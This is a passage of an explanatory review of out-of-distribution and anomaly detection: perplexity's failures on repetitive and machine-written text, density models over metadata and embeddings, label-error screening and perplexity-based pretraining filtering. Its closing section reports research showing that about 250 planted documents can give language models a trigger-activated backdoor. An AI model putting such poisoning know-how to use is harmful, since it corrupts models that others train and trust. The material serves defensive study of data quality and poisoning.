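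Stock phrases and repeated text get high likelihoods. Suppose the log-likelihood of a 20-token sentence averages −3 per token, that of an immediate second copy −0.5, and that of a third −0.1. The perplexity is 20 for one copy, 5.8 for two and 3.3 for three. A page that a faulty program has filled with one sentence would therefore look exceptionally normal, like the blank frames from a broken camera.

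Experiments have shown that repetition makes text more probable under a language model. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) repeated whole texts two, three and four times, and perplexity fell with more repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a sentence becomes more probable as it recurs, especially if it was probable to begin with. One likely cause is that training data contains a lot of repetitive text, according to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025).

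The problem persists in newer models. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) examined short texts with OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The model assigned the lowest perplexities to a text made of repetitions and to one with very simple vocabulary and structure. It assigned the highest to a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. In these few examples, perplexity ranked a correct and inventive text as more unusual than an obviously defective one.

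Language models also tend to assign high likelihood to text written by other language models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used five older models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to tell machine-written text from human writing. The models gave systematically lower perplexity to the machine-written text, so the researchers had to treat low perplexity as the warning sign. Flagging high perplexity to keep machine-written text out of a human collection would therefore rank the documents backwards.

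### A shift in style and a shift in meaning

Arora, Huang and He asked which kinds of out-of-distribution text perplexity can detect. They divided the features of a text into semantic and background features. Semantic features, such as the word "best" in a favourable review, help determine the label a classifier has to predict. Background features, such as genre and style, do not depend on the label. A change from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, while a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift.

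They compared two detectors of similar size on 14 pairs of datasets. For the first, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reference texts (trained it further on them) and scored texts by perplexity. For the second, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, another language model, as a classifier on the same texts and flagged any text whose most probable label had a low probability. The table shows AUROCs for six of the pairs. SNLI, MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another.

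| Reference / foreign | Main shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics / 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text / ten others | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 film reviews / Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB film reviews / Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI / RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
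| MNLI / RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Classifier confidence was better at detecting both semantic shifts, and perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. This is because perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens carry background. A new topic written in the same style changes only some tokens, which weakens its effect on the average. A classifier's confidence depends mainly on the features that predict its labels, so it can miss a complete change of style.

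Detecting a change of style is not always useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. Perplexity separated the two collections almost perfectly, so a screen built on it would have rejected reviews that the classifier handled well. But the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE, so flags on the RTE examples would have been a helpful warning.

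Perplexity and classifier confidence both performed poorly on examples that other researchers had written to expose weaknesses in classifiers. With MNLI as the reference, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.196 when the foreign examples contained "and true is true" five times. It scored 0.045 when the second sentence largely repeated the first but replaced one word with its opposite. The repeated words lowered the perplexity, even though the new word reversed the meaning. Classifier confidence scored 0.516 and 0.553 on the same tests, little better than guessing. A simple word-count classifier trained on such examples reached at least 0.973, so the texts contained enough information to identify them.

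### Summaries and translations

Some language models turn one text into another, such as an article into a summary, and a user can score the output instead of the input. The summary's perplexity measures how predictable it is to the model that wrote it, given the article. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether the output's perplexity reveals unfamiliar inputs. They trained one model to summarise BBC news articles and another to translate English into French.

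Perplexity worked fairly well on informal stories from Reddit, but its results were reversed on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summarizer often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign high probability to a stock sentence like this, which may help explain the reversal.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated both tests with the same types of model. The table compares the AUROCs for perplexity.

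| Task and foreign data | Ren and colleagues, 2022 | Hofmann and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Summaries: Reddit | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| Translation: legal text | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Translation: IT text | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Translation: subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |

The results for summaries agree, but two of the results for translation are almost opposites. This may be partly because Ren and colleagues trained their translation model for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 with a different training algorithm. A user who retrains a model can't assume that its perplexity will still detect the same kinds of foreign text.

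Hofmann and colleagues found perplexity more competitive as a detector for translation than for summaries. They explain that a source sentence leaves little choice of translation, whereas an article has many equally good summaries. A summary can therefore have high perplexity even when the article is familiar. In both studies, the best detectors used embeddings instead of output probabilities.

Hofmann and colleagues also scored input texts directly, which is closer to screening a collection of documents. They used Pythia-160M, a model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The AUROC was 0.992 for Twitter posts, 0.895 for articles about long COVID, 0.859 for clinical notes and 0.651 for posts from the forum 4chan. It was only 0.483 for companies' annual reports, perhaps because their language is formulaic. The average of 0.776 was higher than those of three standard detectors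 based on embeddings, which ranged from 0.653 to 0.693, but lower than the 0.867 average of the researchers' own detector. Perplexity can therefore be a useful signal for raw documents, though Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues replaced likelihood with a comparison of two language models. One is a general base model, and the other is a copy fine-tuned on the reference texts. The score is

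log p_base(text) − log p_tuned(text),

and high values suggest foreign text. The base model plays the part of Bishop's foreign distribution. A uniform distribution over strings of characters would produce almost nothing but gibberish, whereas the base model assumes that foreign texts are ordinary human language from outside the user's field.

The comparison removes much of the effect of length, because each further token lowers both log-likelihoods. Here is an illustration with invented figures.

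| Text | Tokens | Base, per token | Tuned, per token | Tuned, total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference post | 300 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −840 | −120 |
| Foreign sentence | 20 | −3.5 | −3.7 | −74 | +4 |

The foreign sentence looks far more normal than the post when we compare their total likelihoods. But fine-tuning made the sentence less probable and the post more probable, so the sentence looks more foreign than the post when we compare the difference between the models' scores for each text.

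The researchers obtained the AUROCs below with Llama 2 7B. SNIPS and CLINC150 are collections of requests to digital assistants, with some types treated as foreign. In the last three rows, the reference texts are ordinary messages and the foreign ones are spam.

| Test | Likelihood | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups / SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups / IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
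| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron email spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin email spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The perfect score on SST-2 is partly due to text length. A short text that fine-tuning did not affect would score 0, well above the −120 of the long reference post. Length helps the detector in this test, but it could also make short reference posts look out-of-distribution. The result on IMDB is more convincing because those reviews are full paragraphs.

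Plain likelihood clearly performed best on SMS spam. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers deliberately misspell words to avoid filters, so their messages do not resemble the ordinary language that the base model represents. When the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on spam and used it in place of the base model in the ratio, the AUROC rose to 1.000. Knowing what the foreign data look like helped here, as it did with other ratios.

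Short questions are harder to flag. The researchers tried to flag general-knowledge questions using a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics, with mathematics problems as the reference. Comparing the models on the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.214 for SQuAD questions and 0.130 for BoolQ questions. The tuned model often responds to general-knowledge questions with irrelevant calculations, so the researchers then had it answer each question and compared the models on the answer. This raised the AUROCs to 0.638 and 0.614.

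Scoring the answer given the question did better still, at 0.739 and 0.751. But with a model tuned for law, the same score had an AUROC of 0.0045 on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, while scoring the answer alone reached 0.992. The right formula therefore depends on the model and the foreign questions, and a user without labelled examples could easily choose one that ranks almost everything backwards.

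### Foreign to what?

When a model is fine-tuned, the fine-tuning data serves as a definite reference collection. It is much less clear what "out of distribution" means for a general model trained on a large part of all public text.

"Out-of-distribution" could mean text unlike anything in the training data, but users can seldom inspect those data, so researchers sometimes use perplexity as a substitute. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this substitute with OLMo, whose training collection, Dolma, is public. A statement's perplexity was closely related to how often its word sequences appeared in Dolma, so perplexity reflects how familiar the wording is.

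*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes, however, that a model may predict an unseen text well because the text resembles others or uses common phrases. A model may also predict a text well without being able to handle its content. For example, a plainly worded question about an event after the training data were collected may have low perplexity, although the model cannot know the answer.

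A developer may train a model first on web text, then on example conversations, and then on ratings of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that training in several stages makes the reference distribution ambiguous. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a shift for a language model can also involve the user's goals, the form of the interaction or hidden assumptions. These shifts can occur even when the input's wording is ordinary.

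Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by training a model from scratch on a controlled collection. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this with TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. It used single characters as tokens and added errors to a chosen share of the words without changing their length. The researchers knew which inputs were foreign to the model, and by how much, only because its training data was so narrow.

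A user of a general model can instead define a reference distribution for a particular purpose. Suppose a hospital and a law firm each fine-tune a copy of the same base model on their own documents, and both receive a 500-token contract. The contract's average log-likelihood per token is −2.5 under the base model, −2.8 under the hospital's copy and −2.1 under the law firm's copy. Subtracting each copy's total log-likelihood from the base model's gives a score of +150 for the hospital, which suggests the contract is unlike its usual documents, and −200 for the law firm, which suggests the contract is ordinary. The base model's perplexity can't show this difference because it is the same for both.

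The hospital would still have to decide which departments, languages and years its reference documents should cover, and whether to include standard forms. It could set the threshold on reference documents kept out of fine-tuning, separately for each language and length range. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that users adapt their prompts to the answers they receive, so the reference for a chatbot would also need updating.

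## Can images and text be turned into a table that such a model can screen?

Besides a document's text, the hospital in the last example knows which department wrote it, when, in what language and on which form. Perplexity leaves out most of this. A developer could put these facts in a table, add numbers that summarise the content, and screen the rows with an automatic density model.

No one appears to have published a trial of ABDA, CrossCat or a similar automatic model on a table that combines metadata with embeddings, so the evidence for this proposal comes from results with related methods.

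### From a document to a row

1. Choose what one row stands for, such as a message, a whole conversation or an image. A row per conversation can hide one strange message among forty ordinary ones, while a row per message loses the context that makes some messages strange.
2. Build the columns. Metadata supply the source, date and file type. Cheap statistics include length, language, compressed size and average log-probability per token. Add the label, if there is one, and a shortened embedding. Lengths and file sizes usually belong on a log scale, since the choice of scale affects the ranking.
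3. Fit the density model to records that somebody has checked.
4. Score other checked records that were left out of the fit, set the threshold on them, and then score everything else.
5. For each flagged row, compare the probability of each cell with its probability given the rest of the row.

The embedding has to be shortened because it usually contains hundreds of numbers. Their ordinary variation could hide a conflict between a label and a text, just as a hundred unrelated columns could hide the retired 24-year-old. With 512 independent Gaussian columns, the log density would have a standard deviation of 16 nats, compared with about 3 for 20 columns. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since Mansinghka and colleagues ran CrossCat on a table of gene activity with about 10,000 columns and 100 rows. However, ICED was trained only on tables with at most 50 columns.

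Principal component analysis is a common way to shorten an embedding. It keeps the directions in which the checked records vary most, so it can discard a direction in which they hardly vary but a foreign record differs from them. An extra column can guard against this by recording the length of the discarded part of each embedding. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes an existing image detector, ViM, that combines this length with a classifier's outputs.

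### One message, worked through

Suppose a company trains a system to sort customers' messages into billing questions and technical faults. A density model fitted to checked messages has two clusters. For simplicity, each message's embedding is a single number, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster.

| | Billing cluster | Technical cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 60% | 40% |
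| Mean of embedding | −2 | 2 |
| Contains an error code | 3% | 70% |
| Labelled "billing" | 97% | 1.5% |
| Written in German | 10% | 10% |

A new message is in German, contains an error code, has an embedding of 2.3 and is labeled "billing". Its log-likelihood is −8.7, and only about 0.15% of records drawn from this model would score lower. If it were labeled "technical", it would score −4.6.

| Cell | Probability or density alone | Given the other cells |
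|---|---|---|
| German | 10% | 10% |
| Error code present | 30% | 69% |
| Embedding of 2.3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Label "billing" | 59% | 1.5% |

The label is the cell that doesn't fit, because its probability falls 39-fold once the model takes the other cells into account, while the embedding's probability only halves. A reviewer would open the message, check whether it describes a technical fault, and correct the label if it does.

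The language also lowered the score, although it doesn't conflict with any other cell. Being in German rather than English lowers a message's score by 2.2 nats. If the threshold were set at this message's score, the screen would flag about 1% of German messages and 0.06% of English ones. A developer who doesn't want to single out German speakers can score the other cells given the language, which removes the penalty.

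Some flags will be harder to interpret. If the odd cell had been the embedding, the reviewer could not have made sense of the number 2.3. The developer could instead show a few checked messages with similar embeddings, next to a few whose embeddings the model would have predicted from the rest of the row.

An unusual cell can also be correct. Mansinghka and colleagues used CrossCat to check how probable each value in a table of American hospital regions was, given the rest of the data. The number of physician visits to intensive-care patients in McAllen, Texas, was highly improbable. McAllen was already known for relying unusually heavily on equipment instead of physicians' care, so the value reflected a real peculiarity of the region.

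Bhumika K and colleagues offer another way to trace a flag on a batch of records to particular columns. They compare the batch's average likelihood at each node of a probabilistic circuit with the average the circuit implies. The nodes with the largest differences indicate which columns have shifted. Their method so far handles only categories and yes/no values, so a developer would first have to divide the embedding columns into intervals.

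### The closest trials of circuits and CrossCat

Mansinghka and colleagues used CrossCat to model images as a table, though not to screen them. They shrank handwritten digits to 16 × 16 black-or-white pixels, which gave 256 columns, and added the digit's label as one more column. In the fitted model, the border pixels were independent of the label, and the label was grouped with the pixels that depend on which digit was drawn. CrossCat predicted missing labels more accurately than a linear support vector machine but generally less accurately than one with a Gaussian kernel. A model that can predict a label from the other columns can also be used to check whether a recorded label is improbable, as in the worked example, but the researchers did not test CrossCat on wrong labels.

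*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the proposed use. Its system, PCNET, uses a probabilistic circuit fitted to a language model's internal state to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. A small neural network compresses the vector in the model's last layer at the final token, often several thousand numbers, to 128 numbers, which the circuit then scores. Each leaf of the circuit mixes Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t distributions, much as ABDA's leaves mix the candidates in a dictionary.

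Across four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, PCNET's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three sets of questions and between 0.66 and 0.81 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens, the kind of signal that perplexity uses, had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.82 across all four sets.

These figures are not evidence for an unsupervised screen, because PCNET learned from labelled examples of true and false answers. Part of its training objective directly pushes false answers towards low density:

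max(0, γ + log C(false) − log C(true)).

Here C is the circuit's output and γ is the margin by which a true answer should outscore a false one. Low density marks hallucinations largely because the circuit was trained to score false answers lower. Still, the experiment shows that a circuit can score compressed internal states quickly enough to run at every token. The number of compressed columns mattered little. Between 32 and 512 columns, the mean AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.86 with no clear trend.

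### Flows on image and text embeddings

Besides the 47 ordinary tables, Kim and colleagues tested their normalizing flow, an unsupervised density model, on ADBench's ten tables of image and text embeddings. They again fitted it to clean reference rows. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of six other neural detectors.

| Embeddings of | Flow | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.953 | 0.941 |
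| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| MVTec-AD industrial products | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| MNIST-C corrupted digits | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| AG News articles | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.697 | 0.675 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.501 | 0.540 |

The flow ranked first on nine of the ten tables, and none of its results was clearly inverted. But it performed close to chance on SVHN and IMDB.

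Kim and colleagues say embeddings behave better than pixels because they have fewer and less strongly correlated columns. For CIFAR-10, the ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of columns is more than ten times as high for the embeddings as for the raw pixels, so the embedding columns are much harder to predict from each other.

This may explain why the embeddings avoid severe inversion, but it can't explain why some work so much better than others. SVHN embeddings vary in about 18 of 512 directions, or 3.5%, compared with 4.5% for CIFAR-10, yet the AUROC is 0.584 for SVHN and 0.953 for CIFAR-10.

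A more likely reason is that the embeddings contain little of the information the task needs. In the SVHN table, ADBench treats one digit as normal and the others as anomalies, so the detector has to tell digits apart, not house numbers from photographs of animals. ADBench made the image embeddings with a network trained on everyday photographs, a task that gives little training in telling a 3 from an 8. For IMDB and Amazon, the anomalies are negative reviews. Favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same film share most of their subject matter, so a general-purpose text embedding may place them close together. The other detectors also did badly on these tables, which suggests that the problem is in the embeddings rather than the flow.

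Two studies of text embeddings support this. In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired eight embedding models with eight simple detectors on six collections in which about 3% of the texts were anomalies. These are the highest AUROCs they report for each collection.

| Anomalies | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| Email spam | 0.964 |
| False claims about COVID-19 | 0.954 |
| SMS spam | 0.882 |
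| False political statements (LIAR2) | 0.792 |
| Hate speech | 0.642 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.559 |

The figures are higher than a user without labels could expect, because such a user could not pick the best of 64 combinations. The order of the figures is still informative. Spam often contains web addresses, garbled spelling or repetition, and its embeddings formed compact clusters away from the ordinary messages. Embeddings of hateful and offensive texts were scattered among those of normal texts, where no density screen or distance measure can find them. For email spam, a small embedding model did about as well as much larger ones.

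*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared 33 embeddings of each text collection, made with different language models and different ways of combining token vectors into one. Detection performance depended largely on the quality of the embedding, and deep detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest neighbours. For the proposed table of text, trying another embedding is therefore likely to help more than trying another density model.

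### Distances to class centres and to neighbours

Two simple methods set the standard that a full density model has to beat. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z lies from the average embedding μ_c of each class c, in units that account for how the embeddings vary:

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their class averages, and all classes share it. An embedding three units from a class average gets a distance of 9 if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, but a distance of 1 if the standard deviation is 3. The screen flags an input if its distance to the nearest class is large.

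This is also a density model, in which each class has a Gaussian with the same covariance. The log-density under a class is a constant minus half of d_c. ABDA's networks can represent many more shapes of distribution, but they multiply separate distributions within each cluster, so they may need many clusters to approximate a correlation that Σ represents directly.

The nearest-neighbour method assumes no particular distribution. It stores the embeddings of the reference records and measures the distance from a new embedding to the k-th closest of them. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that these comparisons can require a lot of computation for large datasets, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only the class averages and one matrix. However, the Mahalanobis method requires class labels.

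Kim and Yoon compared both methods on embeddings from image classifiers and averaged the AUROC over several out-of-distribution datasets. For ImageNet, they also averaged the results over three networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |

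Mahalanobis++ adds one step to the plain method, which is to first divide each embedding by its length. Müller and Hein (2025) introduced this step in *Mahalanobis++* after finding that the lengths varied far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. Under the plain method, images with short embeddings tended to look familiar whatever they showed. All-black or other single-colour images often produce little activity in a network and therefore have short embeddings, so the blank frame from a broken camera could also pass this screen. On three networks, the plain method failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, but failed none once the lengths were equalised.

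Müller and Hein tested three simple detectors on 44 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that kept 95% of ordinary images. On average, the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5% of foreign images, the corrected version missed 34.9% and nearest neighbours missed 48.9%.

MahaVar adds another signal, the variance of an image's distances to the classes. Training tends to pull the embeddings of each class into a tight cluster, far from the other clusters. A familiar image is then close to one class and far from the rest, while a foreign image is more nearly the same distance from all of them, so MahaVar counts higher variance as a sign that an image is familiar. Variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.599 on ImageNet, but including it improved the combined score. Kim and Yoon chose the weight for variance using some foreign images, which a user may not have.

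No ranking of these methods holds everywhere. Nearest neighbours came first on CIFAR-10, and *COMBOOD* (2026) found that they beat a Mahalanobis method on both similar and very different foreign images. Gaussian mixtures could fit the embeddings more closely, but Müller and Hein report that they have so far not worked as add-on detectors for networks trained on ImageNet. An automatic model may therefore not outperform simpler methods on embeddings alone, even if it is more flexible.

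### What an embedding loses

An encoder can map an unfamiliar input to the same embedding as a very different, familiar one. Any detector that uses only embeddings must then give both inputs the same score. A better density model can't help, because the encoder has already removed the difference between them.

Something close to this may have happened with recordings of brain activity. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) altered recordings in several ways and measured the Mahalanobis distance between their embeddings and those of known classes. The distance detected shuffled channels and changes in the sampling rate better than scores based on the network's predictions did. But it did worse than guessing at detecting recordings whose slow waves had been filtered out. Those recordings must have tended to be closer to the known classes than the intact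 ones were, perhaps because the filter removed variation that had kept ordinary recordings away from the class averages.

An encoder's training affects which details it discards, and one trained to classify can ignore any detail that doesn't help it choose a class. *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a 2026 paper, reports that center loss, a training method that pulls embeddings towards the centre of their class, makes OOD detection worse. This seems at odds with MahaVar, which benefits from tight clusters. Tight clusters make familiar images easy to recognise, but a network forced to produce them may also place unfamiliar images inside them.

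Encoders that learn without labels can fail too. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) compared two encoders trained on handwritten digits. A variational autoencoder placed digits and foreign images in the same range, which made the foreign images almost impossible to detect. An encoder built from a probabilistic circuit separated most foreign images from the digits, except for pictures of clothing. The researchers call their work an initial exploration, and digits are an easy reference set.

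An embedding can therefore reveal that an input is unusual only in the respects that the encoder learned to represent. A network trained to recognise objects may give a blurred photograph of a dog nearly the same embedding as an ordinary one. Simple statistics computed from the raw file, such as average brightness, compressed size or the share of repeated words, can preserve a difference that the embedding has lost.

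### When the full table should do better

A mixed density model should have the advantage when each part of a record is ordinary but the parts don't fit together. The embedding of the mislabelled message, 2.3, is only 0.3 standard deviations from the centre of the technical cluster. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster would pass it, because its text is typical of a technical message.

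To check labels alone, the developer could more simply measure the distance from the message to the centre of the class that its label names. Here that distance is 4.3 standard deviations, so the message would stand out without any automatic model.

Estimating a separate centre and covariance matrix for each group becomes impractical when several columns matter at once. With 5 sources, 12 languages and 40 labels, there are 2,400 possible groups, so 20,000 checked records would average about eight per group, too few for these estimates. ABDA and CrossCat can pool groups that behave alike and score rows with missing metadata. They can also identify which cell is improbable, whereas a distance gives the reviewer only a number.

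If the metadata are uninformative and the foreign inputs differ only in content, the extra columns mostly add noise and make the model flag rare but harmless sources. A corrected Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours would then work better, and both are far easier to set up.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by replacing the embedding columns with one column for the nearest class and another for the distance to it. The mislabelled message would then have "technical" as its nearest class and "billing" as its label, so a reviewer could see the conflict without interpreting an embedding. An input far from every class would have an unusually large distance. However, the density model could no longer detect unusual positions within a class, such as that of a billing message about a product the company doesn't sell.

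## Can the screen find bad or unusual training examples?

A developer screening a training set may be looking for corrupted records, wrong labels, unwanted copies or text that an attacker has planted. The set will also contain rare records that are correct. Low density identifies only some of these, as the earlier two-cluster model of customer messages shows. The messages below are all in English, and the last column shows the probability of the recorded label given the other cells.

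| Message | Log-likelihood | Probability of its label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary billing message | −1.6 | 97% |
| Technical message wrongly labelled "billing" | −6.5 | 1.5% |
| Correct billing message about an unusual product | −7.7 | 97% |
| Garbled message labelled "technical" | −15.7 | 98.5% |
| The same garbled message, once near-copies make up 1% of the set | −2.5 | almost 100% |

The garbled message has an embedding of 7, five standard deviations from the nearest cluster, so any sensible threshold would flag it. Density screens are best suited to finding isolated corruption like this.

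The correctly labelled message about an unusual product has an embedding 3.5 standard deviations from the centre of the billing cluster. It scores lower than the mislabelled message, so a threshold that flags the mislabelled message also flags the correctly labelled one.

The copies hide the garbled message completely. Like the broken import described earlier, they form their own cluster when included in the fit, here with a standard deviation of 0.05, and this raises the message's score by 13.

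### Wrong labels and near-copies

The log-likelihood of a labelled record has two parts:

log p(input, label) = log p(input) + log p(label | input).

Only the second part concerns the label. The first part varies a lot between inputs and can easily hide differences in the second, so a search for wrong labels should rank records by the second part alone. In the table, this would put the mislabelled message first and would not flag the unusual product.

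Any classifier that outputs probabilities can supply this score, so the developer doesn't need a density model for it. The classifier should not have trained on the record it scores, because a flexible one can memorise a wrong label and then predict it confidently. Developers commonly split the data into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every record has a score.

The method finds scattered mistakes better than systematic ones. If annotators misread their instructions and label 90% of refund requests as technical faults, the classifier will learn to label refund requests as technical faults, and the screen will flag the correctly labelled 10%.

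To find near-copies, the developer needs to compare records directly. Semantic deduplication, a standard method, clusters documents by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates. *Spokes* (2026) uses it as one of its baselines for selecting pretraining text. The developer should remove near-copies before fitting the density model, since they would otherwise distort the fit.

### Choosing pretraining text by perplexity

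The largest body of evidence on using likelihood to filter training data comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly web text. Researchers score each document by its perplexity under a small reference model, keep the documents in one part of the score range, train a new model on them and measure how good that model is. This tests whether filtering helps the new model, not whether the removed documents were bad.

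In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on the low-, middle- and high-perplexity documents from a sample of the web. The middle documents worked best. A model trained on the middle half had about 1% lower perplexity on held-out web text than one trained on everything, and training on the middle 30% worked almost as well. The low-perplexity documents made poor training data, which fits the earlier finding that repetitive text gets low perplexity. A screen that removed only high-perplexity documents would have kept them.

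Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that the best range depends on the collection. They used a reference model with 125 million parameters to choose training text for models with 1 billion or 3 billion. The scores below are average accuracies on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.

| Collection and model size | All text | Best half | Which half |
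|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 1 billion | 13.73 | 15.62 | Most surprising |
| The Pile, 3 billion | 18.63 | 20.67 | Most surprising |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.84 | 15.35 | Middle |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.20 | 19.79 | Middle |

An ordinary density screen would have discarded part of the most surprising half of the Pile, which was the half that trained the better model. General web pages make up about 16% of the Pile, which also has large sections of scientific papers, code and legal text, while about 81% of Dolma comes from a web crawl. Keeping the most surprising half of the Pile nearly doubled the share of two web sources and cut the shares of PubMed Central, arXiv and GitHub by at least a factor of three. The filter therefore selected partly by type of text rather than by quality.

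That choice lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.4 to 3.3 on Dolma, even though the overall averages rose.

Ankner and colleagues also found that pruning made their 1-billion-parameter models worse at predicting held-out text from the original collection, the Pile, raising perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51. Marion and colleagues used this measure, so the filter would have appeared to fail in their evaluation even though it was successful.

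A score that takes much less computation can work just as well. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) ignored context and used only how common each token is in the whole collection. They computed the average log frequency of each document's tokens and the standard deviation of the frequencies, then discarded the documents farthest from the median on either measure. Pages made up mostly of line breaks or special characters had unusual averages, and lists of nouns without sentences had unusual standard deviations.

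| Filter (1.5-billion-parameter model, Dolma) | Average over five skills | Symbolic problems | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | None |
| Middle half by perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU hours |
| Token frequencies | 9.20 | 11.13 | 15 minutes |

Both filters did better than no filter on average but worse on symbolic problems. The researchers also mixed questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam benchmark, into the collection. These questions were some of the most useful text in it, but a perplexity filter set to keep half of the documents kept only 29% of them, fewer than random selection would have kept. The frequency filter kept 63%.

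*AutoData* (2026) still used the middle perplexity band as one of its baselines. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to recognise high-quality text are the most effective filters in practice. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case where selecting text by writing style gave the lowest perplexity but hardly improved the trained model over uniform selection.

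The newest challenge to filtering itself comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which compared a web sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough. These larger models also tolerated added documents of random letters, and with enough training, adding documents with shuffled words usually improved them.

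None of the five filters used perplexity, so the result doesn't directly overturn the studies above. The result also depends on a lot of computing. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered 240-trillion-token web collection would overtake training on one of its filtered versions at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest current training runs. Still, the result weakens the case for deleting text merely because it is unusual.

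The researchers suspect that large models can absorb odd inputs but not wrong associations between inputs and outputs. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will presumably learn it. That claim is fluent and about an ordinary subject, so it resembles a wrong label more than a corrupted record. In a brief search on four school and university subjects, the researchers found at least ten times as many web documents supporting correct answers as refuting them. Someone could change that balance for a chosen subject by planting text.

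### How few planted documents are enough

An attacker can create a backdoor in a model by planting training documents that teach it to misbehave when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, which researchers had previously used to describe such attacks.

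The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though, at the standard amount of training for each size, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents.

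The published percentages are consistent with the token counts. Planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model.

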